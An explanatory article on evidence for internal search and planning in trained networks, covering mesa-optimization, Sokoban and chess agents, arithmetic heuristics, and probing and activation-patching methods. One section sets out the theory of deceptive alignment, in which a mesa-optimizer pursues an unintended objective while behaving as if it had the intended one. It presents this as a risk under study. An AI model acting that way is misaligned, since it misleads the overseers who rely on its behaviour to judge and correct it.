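# Evidence for internal search and planning inside trained neural networks

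## Networks, search algorithms and the idea of a mesa-optimizer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which an automatic training process sets by trial and correction. Some trained networks play strong chess, solve puzzles in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable, or write lines of verse that end in a rhyme, and all of this looks like thinking ahead. Older chess programs chose moves using search, a procedure written by a programmer that works through possible moves and replies and compares where they lead. Most neural networks contain no such procedure when training starts, so researchers have examined the inside of trained networks to find out whether training produces one.

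### What happens inside a network

The numbers that training sets are the network's weights. The numbers that the network computes from one particular input are its activations. They come in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the rule for one layer, which in shortened notation reads:

x_next = f(W x + b)

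Here x is the list of activations in one layer and x_next the list in the following layer. W is a grid of weights, b is a list of adjustable constants, and f is a simple nonlinear function that lets stacked layers do more than a single layer could. A common choice for f, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With ReLU, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0 outputs 2 when it receives the activations 3 and 4. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and a method called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ with every input.

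A feedforward network with ten layers can carry out at most ten sequential steps, though each layer can do many computations in parallel. Because the later steps of a search depend on the earlier ones, the whole search has to fit within the network's depth.

Recurrent networks can do more sequential computation because they apply the same layers repeatedly and carry a memory, the hidden state, from each step to the next. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with three recurrent layers that run three times before every action. This amounts to nine layers of sequential computation per action, and the hidden state then passes on to the next action. Recurrence also makes networks slower, because each step needs the result of the previous one. As Hanada points out, a computer therefore cannot work on all the steps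 of a long input at once.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them all in parallel. Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others, converts the products into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In a passage about DNA, attention can carry information from "DNA" to a later "Franklin", which helps the network identify Rosalind rather than Benjamin. In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

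Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total kept for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself, but later layers read from it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. If a transformer works out a future chess move on the way to choosing its present one, the residual stream is the obvious place to look for that future move. The number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can compute in sequence for each token. A language model can extend that sequence only by writing tokens that it then reads back in.

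Networks that play games usually have two outputs. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the value network estimates, as a single number, how well things will turn out from the current state. The two often share most of their layers. They are typically trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and its weights are adjusted so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. A model-based agent also has a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and can use it to try out actions before taking them. A model-free agent is given no explicit model of its environment and no planning procedure. In describing two standard model-free methods, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, wrote that their networks select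 actions "with no lookahead", and likened this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. That correctly describes what the designers built, but whether it also describes the trained network is an empirical question.

### Search with a tree

In classical artificial intelligence, search is written in code that anyone can read. Suppose a chess player can either capture a pawn with her queen or move her king to safety, and her opponent has two sensible replies to each move. A search program applies the rules of chess to predict the four resulting positions and scores each from her point of view.

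| Her move | Opponent's reply | Score of the resulting position |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | Retreat | +2 |
| Capture the pawn | Trap the queen | −8 |
| Move the king | Attack | 0 |
| Move the king | Exchange pieces | +1 |

The opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for her, so the capture is worth −8 and the king move 0, and the program moves the king. Assuming the best reply at every turn is called minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the combination of a search function and an evaluation function, which does the scoring, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts.

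A player could also move the king without considering any reply. She might have learned never to take a pawn with the queen when an enemy knight covers the way back. Such a rule is a heuristic. It maps features of the current position directly to a move, without representing what follows. It is fast, and it is right as long as the position resembles those in which she learned it.

Search is slow because trees grow quickly. If every position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead, two by each side, produces 810,000 final positions. Chess engines therefore skip branches that cannot change the decision. In the table, once the program has found that the king move is worth 0 and that one reply to the capture leads to −8, it does not need to examine the other reply.

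Monte Carlo tree search saves effort in another way, by sampling. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program in which a neural network guides the sampling. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves down the tree. At every position along the path, the algorithm favours moves that it has rarely tried, to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and that led to good values in earlier simulations. At the end of the path, the network estimates the position's value, and the algorithm includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. After many simulations, the good moves from the current position have the most visits, and each move's share of the visits gives its probability. The network's guidance makes the search far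 more selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games.

The shares of visits also make good training material. Suppose the policy network at first gives the pawn capture 60 percent and the king move 40. The search follows both, runs into the trapped queen, and ends with 10 percent of its visits on the capture and 90 on the king move. Those figures are better than the network's first guess because they take into account what happens next, so training can use them as the target. AlphaZero's loss puts this in one line:

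loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value estimate v with the actual result of the game z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third, scaled by c, keeps the weights θ from growing too large. An improved network guides a better search, which supplies better targets for training the network. Anthony and colleagues, who developed a similar method for the board game Hex, describe the tree search as a slow expert and the network as its fast apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a network can generalise over many positions, whereas a search finds a strong move only for the position it starts from.

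AlphaZero's tree search runs outside its network, in ordinary program code. An operator can switch the search off and have the policy network choose a move in a single forward pass.

### Optimizers that training might produce

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would follow if training produced a network that itself performs search. They define a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or similar elements for those that score high on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches possible weights for those with a low loss. A network trained by gradient descent may or may not fit it. If it does, the network is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant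 as the Greek opposite of *meta*, "below" instead of "above"), and the criterion by which it selects among its options is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network as a whole and does not imply that some part of it contains a separate agent.

The definition depends on a system's internal mechanism, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network can achieve a low loss without searching, because training selected weights that work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger conceded that optimization is notoriously hard to define and said that the paper had deliberately chosen a mechanistic definition. Other researchers have proposed looser and stricter tests for what counts as search.

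The safety worry arises because programmers specify only the training objective, and training keeps whatever internal objective, or mesa-objective, happens to score well on it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze. In training all the doors are red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the red objects. A bundle of heuristics could make the same mistake, but an optimizer is more troubling because it could pursue the wrong goal competently, working out new routes to red objects in mazes unlike any it had met. Hubinger and colleagues identify two dangers. A system might carry out powerful optimization that its makers never intended and take extreme actions as a result. Even where its makers do want it to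 optimize, it might optimize for something else. In the worst case, which they call deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer behaves as if it had the intended objective when it does not.

In 2019 this was a theoretical argument. The paper says that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and leaves open whether later ones would. It also assumes that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though it notes in a footnote that this is unclear.

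Why expect training to produce search at all? The paper's answer is that search pays when situations vary a great deal. Let P be the total effort that training can spend on improving behaviour, and N the number of different situations, each of which calls for its own strategy. Let x be the effort that the trained network itself spends on choosing well when it runs, and f(x) the training effort needed to get a network that can do this. Training spreads what is left over across all N situations, so each one receives

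(P − f(x)) / N + x

As N grows, only the first term shrinks. If f(x) were x², for example, the best x would be N/2, until f(x) reaches P. More of the optimization should therefore move into the network as the world becomes more varied.

The formula's weakness is its assumption that every situation needs its own strategy. In chess, one good rule about queens and guarded pawns covers an enormous number of positions, and to that extent heuristics can stretch much further than the formula allows. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model and list some factors that favour search and others that favour heuristics. A bias towards compact solutions favours search, because a short procedure for solving mazes can replace a long list of turns. A memory that lets a network build on its earlier results also favours search. Limits on computing time favour heuristics worked out during training. Gradient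 descent may also never arrive at a search algorithm if the half-built versions perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless guess that if a simple network could learn to play chess well under reasonable limits on computing, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

That guess is hard to check, as AlphaZero's policy network shows. Its training targets came from a tree search, so the better it has learned them, the more often it picks the move that the search would have picked, whatever goes on inside it. In the position with the pawn, its layers might represent the capture, then the reply that traps the queen, and reject the capture for that reason. Or the pattern of queen, pawn and knight might directly raise the probability of the king move. The network would move the king in either case, so playing well in one forward pass doesn't show whether a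 network has learned to search or has learned the answers that search would give.

Some mechanisms may fall between search and heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan, a sequence of future actions, from searching, which requires generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network could have a single plan and act on it without comparing it with others. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) set out to train small transformers on mazes. They also expected some of the possible mechanisms to fall on a continuum between search and heuristics, and warned that a sophisticated search may be hard to distinguish from crude rules that work well enough on the given mazes. They proposed testing the networks on mazes of a different size, or with more than one route to the exit, where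 a real search should work better than memorised patterns. Such tests help, but a broad enough set of heuristics will pass some of them too. For stronger evidence, researchers have to read the network's activations, change them and check whether its choice of move also changes.

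## Three views of what a trained network computes

Researchers disagree about what to look for inside a trained network. Some expect a planning algorithm, at least in tasks that penalize short-sighted moves. Others expect a large stock of heuristics. A few think the choice between the two is badly posed. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "plan" and "search" to mean different things.

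### Learned planning

The case for learned planning starts from tasks for which rules about the present position seem insufficient. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and cannot pull them back, so the harm from a bad push may appear only many moves later. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the game is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works on every level. A set of rules about what boxes and walls look like should eventually fail on some level.

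Neural networks can also implement a planning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, an agent designed to run a tree search inside its network, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar. Some networks without a built-in planner already behave like one, solving more puzzles when researchers give them extra computation before the first move.

People who hold this view now also cite evidence from inside networks. Bush and colleagues conclude that a Sokoban agent forms plans and acts on them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues conclude that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents some of its own later moves and relies on those representations. They studied difficult puzzles because look-ahead seemed most likely there, and they do not claim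 that the network looks ahead in every position.

### A bag of heuristics

The most detailed example of a network that uses heuristics comes from arithmetic. Children learn a compact subtraction algorithm at school that works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models have learned anything like it. They studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

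To find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic, researchers replaced one activation at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers raise the score of the correct answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get the problems right. Most of them respond to a simple numerical pattern. One unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

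Several units together determine the answer. For example, if one unit makes results from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for results that end in 8, their combined effect is strongest for 158, 168 and 178. A few more patterns like these can make 158 the most likely result. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They were able to sort 91 percent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation into such pattern types.

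They then switched off all the units of one type. Accuracy on the matching sums fell by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy did not collapse, partly because every sum fits several patterns. When they switched off units of several types that all matched one sum, the model failed far more often than when they switched off equally many units that did not match. They repeated this on saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from earlier in its training. Switching off 25 matching units per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

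This is evidence about planning only by analogy, because arithmetic involves no sequence of actions. Llama3-8B also reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that the school method uses. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digit by digit might give different results. They also chose the pattern types by eye. Still, the models do well at arithmetic without having learned the compact, reliable algorithm that exists for it.

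The layout of modern networks gives another reason to expect many shallow computations. In a residual network, each block adds its output to what it received, as the layers of a transformer do. For two blocks, f₁ and f₂, and an input y₀, the result is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, either one, or neither. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ such paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from a trained image classifier that had 54 of them. Deleting any single block made little difference. In a conventional network, which has only one path, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting several blocks from the residual network, or shuffling their order, raised its error gradually. During training, almost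 all of the signal that adjusts the weights came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks. When they retrained the network with only 23 blocks active at a time, it did as well as the full one, with an error of 5.96 percent compared with 6.10 percent.

Jenner and colleagues, who argue for look-ahead, cite the work of Veit and colleagues as a point in favour of heuristics. If every step of a search depends on the step before, deleting or swapping layers should break it. A gradual decline in performance looks more like a vote among many short computations. But Veit and colleagues studied image classifiers, which have no obvious need for long chains of dependent steps. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that the paths that matter become deeper during training. A path of 5 to 17 blocks is also short only compared with 54, and might have room for a few moves of look-ahead.

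Both camps can cite a result from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the search engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimates. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Neither the program nor the network's architecture has a search through replies built in. The largest version, with 16 layers and 270 million weights, nevertheless reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero using tree search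 and 99.8 percent for Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation, and that people should stop seeing large transformers as mere pattern recognisers. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, which rules out memorised positions as the explanation. The network could still be relying on heuristics, because the study measured only its outputs, and enough general rules about forks, pins and exposed kings would also work in new positions.

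One comparison by Ruoss and colleagues gives indirect evidence about what happens inside the network. A search that advances layer by layer needs many layers, so they varied the depth of a smaller network while keeping its number of weights fixed.

| Layers | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 40.5 |
| 8 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 81.3 |
| 32 | 79.5 |

Depth helps only up to a point. An internal search of a few moves could produce this pattern, but so could heuristics that build on one another.

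The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. It could start on one forced checkmate and switch to another a move later, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a chance of winning above 99 percent. This looks like a lack of planning, but the training data also contributed to the problem because they scored every forced checkmate as 100 percent, however many moves it took.

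### Steering without search

That network can replace a search engine fairly well, whatever it does internally. Some AI safety writers doubt that the label "search" matters as much as the other two camps assume.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. Selection generates options, scores them and keeps the best, as a chess program does with moves. Control reacts to conditions as they arise and steers them towards some result, as a thermostat regulates room temperature without comparing possible futures. Demski notes that a controller need not contain an explicit representation of what it optimizes, so an observer may have to infer its goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit equally well. He objects to Hubinger and colleagues reserving the word "optimizer" for selection.

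Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and define it as whatever a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. They give it a lesser role because everything has one, even a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

Demski applies his contrast to trained networks by distinguishing two products of training. Mesa-search is an explicit search inside the network, and mesa-control is effective steering, whether or not the network contains a search. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search, a claim he expects to be contentious. For example, if the agent that learned to head for red objects instead of doors does so through a few hundred learned reactions, it is not a mesa-optimizer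 under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, but it still ends up in the wrong place. Their definition would also exclude humans, their main example of optimizers produced by evolution, if no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by its behavior, without reference to its internal mechanism. It is a physically closed system that includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, and it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A building site together with its builders fits this definition, because the builders will rebuild a wall that collapses. A capped bottle of water does not, because if the cap is removed and the water spills, nothing brings it back. Applying the definition to a trained agent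 would mean starting it in many different states, disturbing it and observing where it ends up.

That suits anyone who mainly worries about what a system will do, but it is less help in predicting how the system will respond to untested disturbances. Learned reactions may fail in a new kind of maze where a search would find a way through, and the point of asking about mechanism is to know this in advance. Hubinger and colleagues offer no precise test either. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of their paper posted separately online, they concede that it would be hard to judge whether a given model is an optimizer.

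### One grid, several mechanisms

A small grid shows how little a single move reveals. An agent (A) has to reach a goal (G), and # marks a wall.

```
. . . . .
. # # # .
A . . . G
```

The short route runs along the bottom and takes 4 moves. The long route goes up, across the top and down, and takes 8. At least three mechanisms would start by moving right. A lookup table stores the answer for this exact grid. A heuristic moves towards the goal whenever the next square is free. A search follows both routes, compares their lengths and takes the shorter one.

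Adding a column to the grid distinguishes the lookup table from the heuristic and the search. The table has no entry for the wider grid, while the other two still move right. One can tell those two apart by blocking the short route at its far end.

```
. . . . .
. # # # .
A . . # G
```

The square next to the agent is still free, so the heuristic moves right, into a dead end. The search finds that only the upper route is open and moves up. A slightly better heuristic would also move up here, because its rule is to go up whenever a wall stands between the agent and the goal in the same row. This rule doesn't involve future steps either. Opening two squares in the middle row makes this rule fail.

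```
. . . . .
. # . . .
A . . # G
```

Now the agent can move right twice, go around the wall and arrive in 6 moves, while the route via the top takes 8. An agent that searches moves right, while one that uses the improved heuristic moves up. One could patch the heuristic again, and a large network has room for thousands of patches.

Researchers can test the difference directly by intervening inside the network. In the first grid, a search must hold some quantity for each route, 4 for one and 8 for the other, and the lookup table and the heuristics contain no such quantity. If researchers can locate the quantity for the short route and raise it from 4 to 10, an agent that searches should move up, even though the grid is unchanged.

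### Five criteria, from weak to strong

Definitions of planning and search differ over how much of the following they require.

| Criterion | What it would mean in the first grid |
|---|---|
| A representation of the future | At the start, the activations contain information about squares that the agent will cross later |
| Use of that representation | Changing this information changes the agent's move |
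| Comparison of alternatives | The activations represent both routes, and the choice depends on how they compare |
| Prediction of consequences | The activations represent where each route leads |
| An explicit objective | Some identifiable part of the network scores routes by length, and reversing it would send the agent the long way round |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why representing a future word is not enough to show planning. If a language model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens from its activations, yet the task requires no planning. They therefore set two conditions. The model's representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that the later word fits. A model that represents "accountant" early,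 and therefore writes "an" instead of "a", meets both. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and this may well cause it to write "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" anyway, so Hanna and Ameisen would probably not count this as planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a similar standard for what they call a causally represented plan. A simple probe must be able to read the agent's future actions from its activations, and editing the activations must change those actions to match. Jenner and colleagues claim about as much when they say that a chess network looks ahead. They looked for future moves along a single line of play. They reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, and they left open whether the network does this.

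The criteria are not strictly ordered, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning shows. Under that definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Older definitions required an explicit model of the environment, but Bush and colleagues accept any method of prediction. They also count improving a bad plan as evidence of evaluation. An agent that drafts one route, detects a dead end and repairs the route could therefore qualify without ever representing two routes at once.

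Taufeeque and colleagues define search as evaluating several plans, though the plans may be incomplete and the evaluation rough. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to explicitly represent the objective it uses to choose among options. Their definition is looser in one respect, because the options can be any kind of output, not just future actions.

These choices affect researchers' conclusions. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. studied Sokoban agents of the same design. Bush et al. concluded that their agent plans. Taufeeque et al. found a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search, because they could not find a value attached to each plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later presented further work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, in which they reported a transition model and "sort of a value function", and called the network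 a mesa-optimizer. New findings explain some of this change, and the rest depends on how broadly one defines a value function.

### Where the predictions differ

Other disagreements are empirical rather than verbal, because the views predict different things about a network's activations. If a network plans, a probe should be able to read its later moves from its activations before it makes the first one, and editing that information should change what the network does. If it runs on heuristics, a probe might still read future moves, because the features that drive its behaviour also predict what it will do next, but editing that information should have little effect on the present move.

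Removing part of the network should also have different effects depending on whether it uses heuristics or planning. Removing a heuristic should worsen performance on the cases that share its surface pattern, as it did in the arithmetic models. Removing the part of a planner that extends a route by one more step should worsen performance on every case that needs a long route, whatever the position looks like, without affecting cases that need only a short one.

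Testing whether a network improves with extra computation separates the views less well. Given more computation steps, a planner should produce a longer and more accurate plan, while a bag of heuristics that all respond at once should gain little. But heuristics that repair a draft plan a little at a time could also benefit from the extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues regard most of their evidence as compatible with either account.

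The three views differ most on the options that a network rejects. If a network runs a full search, researchers should find traces of those options and some score for them, and raising a rejected option's score should make the network choose it. A network that looks ahead along a single line needs to represent only the line it follows. Demski's position allows for a network that reaches its goal from almost anywhere and recovers from disturbances, even though researchers find no rejected options or scores inside it. Such a network would not be a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it could still be dangerous if its goal were wrong.

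## How probes and interventions test for a plan

Researchers use probes to read a network's activations, and several kinds of intervention to change them.

### Reading activations with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the trained network on many inputs, save its activations and label them with the information they hope to find there. For an agent that pushes boxes, the label for a square might be the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". Researchers get these labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and test the classifier on levels it was not trained on.

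A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each label k. It gives the label a score, called a logit:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If g is (2, −1, 3) and the weights for "up" are (1, 0, 1), then the logit for "up" is 5. If the weights for "never" are (0, 2, 1), its logit is 1. If these are the only two labels, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities gives "up" a probability of 98 percent.

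Accuracy is a poor measure of such a probe, because agents never push a box off most squares. Suppose that on a board of 64 squares the right label is "never" for 60 and "right" for 4. A probe that always answers "never" is correct 94 percent of the time and has found nothing. Researchers therefore use the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct) with recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

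F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A probe that always predicts "never" scores 0.97 on "never" and 0 on "right", so its macro F1 is 0.48.

A probe may get a high macro F1 by computing the answer itself rather than reading a plan from the network. If a box stands next to a target with nothing in the way, for example, a probe could predict where it will go from the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board. Another baseline is a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted considerable information even from random networks. In chess, Jenner and colleagues' probe reached 92 percent accuracy on the trained network and 15 percent on a random copy. Neither baseline rules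 out that the network uses heuristics, because the features behind heuristics can also predict later moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their probes read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

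| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicts meaningless labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

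A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to successive points in a chain of written reasoning, where position alone helps predict the label. Its control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. In Sokoban, a probe could exploit position on the board, because the player can't push a box out of a corner.

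### Information that the network does not use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something that plays no part in the network's decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe read tense from one of these networks with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. When they started with random ones instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent, still above chance.

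A weak probe result doesn't rule out a component's involvement either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations from the parts of the image that contained the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

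### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests for use directly. In the earlier chess example, the queen should not take the pawn because a knight covers her way back. Call this the clean position, and call a copy with the knight somewhere harmless the corrupted one. The procedure is then:

1. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean position, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
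3. Let the later layers continue as normal, and record how far the king move loses support.
4. Repeat this for every place of interest.

If support drops sharply, the activation held something that differs between the two positions and that the network needed.

Researchers often measure the drop in log odds, which for a probability p are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In one of their chess experiments, Jenner and colleagues measured an average drop of 1.88. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1 and log odds of 0. After the drop the log odds are −1.88, so the odds are e^(−1.88), or about 0.153. The new probability is 0.153 / 1.153, about 13 percent. From other starting points, the same drop looks quite different:

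| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.88 | 13% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.72 | 94% |

Two patches that remove the same amount of support can thus lower the probability by 37 percentage points in one case and 5 in another. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against relying on probabilities alone. They prefer logit differences because a transformer's components add their contributions on the logit scale.

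They also explain that copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary, while copying from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two attention heads both carry the information about the knight's threat, and either one is enough. Corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss both. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings back the king move. If the network needs both heads, corrupting one removes the king move, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

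Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Moving the knight lets researchers trace how the network handles that threat, but they will miss components that recognise the pawn, however important those are. Researchers therefore have to guess what matters when they choose the corrupted position. A drastic change to the board would alter so many activations that they could learn nothing specific about look-ahead from the result.

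### Removing and adding activations

Unlike patching, ablation needs no second input. Researchers set an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and check what the network can no longer do. The average is usually the better choice, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Both methods are less precise than patching because they remove everything the component was doing.

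Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a component normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, removing it might then lower that logit by only 0.6. In a network with many backups, ablation could therefore make each part of a plan look unnecessary when tested alone.

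Steering adds information instead of removing it. Researchers take the weights that a probe learned for label k and add them to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

In the numerical example above, adding the weights for "never" changes g from (2, −1, 3) to (2, 1, 4). The probe's logits for "up" and "never" are then both 6, so the probability of "up" falls from 98 to 50 percent. Adding the weights again gives logits of 7 and 11 and raises the probability of "never" to 98 percent. These changes are not evidence about the network, because adding w_k always raises the probe's logit for k, whether or not any later layer uses that direction. The only informative result is what the network does after the edit. A recurrent network may overwrite the edit at its next step, which is one reason to repeat it, as Bush and colleagues did with part of their edit.

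### Activations outside their normal range

All these interventions can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations for one kind of input are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The paper also reports similar shifts in real networks for three common kinds of intervention.

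This is often harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But it can switch on a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. If that pathway happens to produce the expected answer, the experiment will appear to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily an intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. It planted hidden pathways in four language models. These were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. Such false successes were most common with a method that searches for whichever direction in the activations gives the expected answer when swapped. On prompts that called for "he" or "she", between 81 and 100 percent of the method's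 successes came mainly through planted pathways, for the types of pathway that drove individual units outside their normal range. Checking how far the altered activations lay from normal ones did not help detect the false successes, which on this task tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

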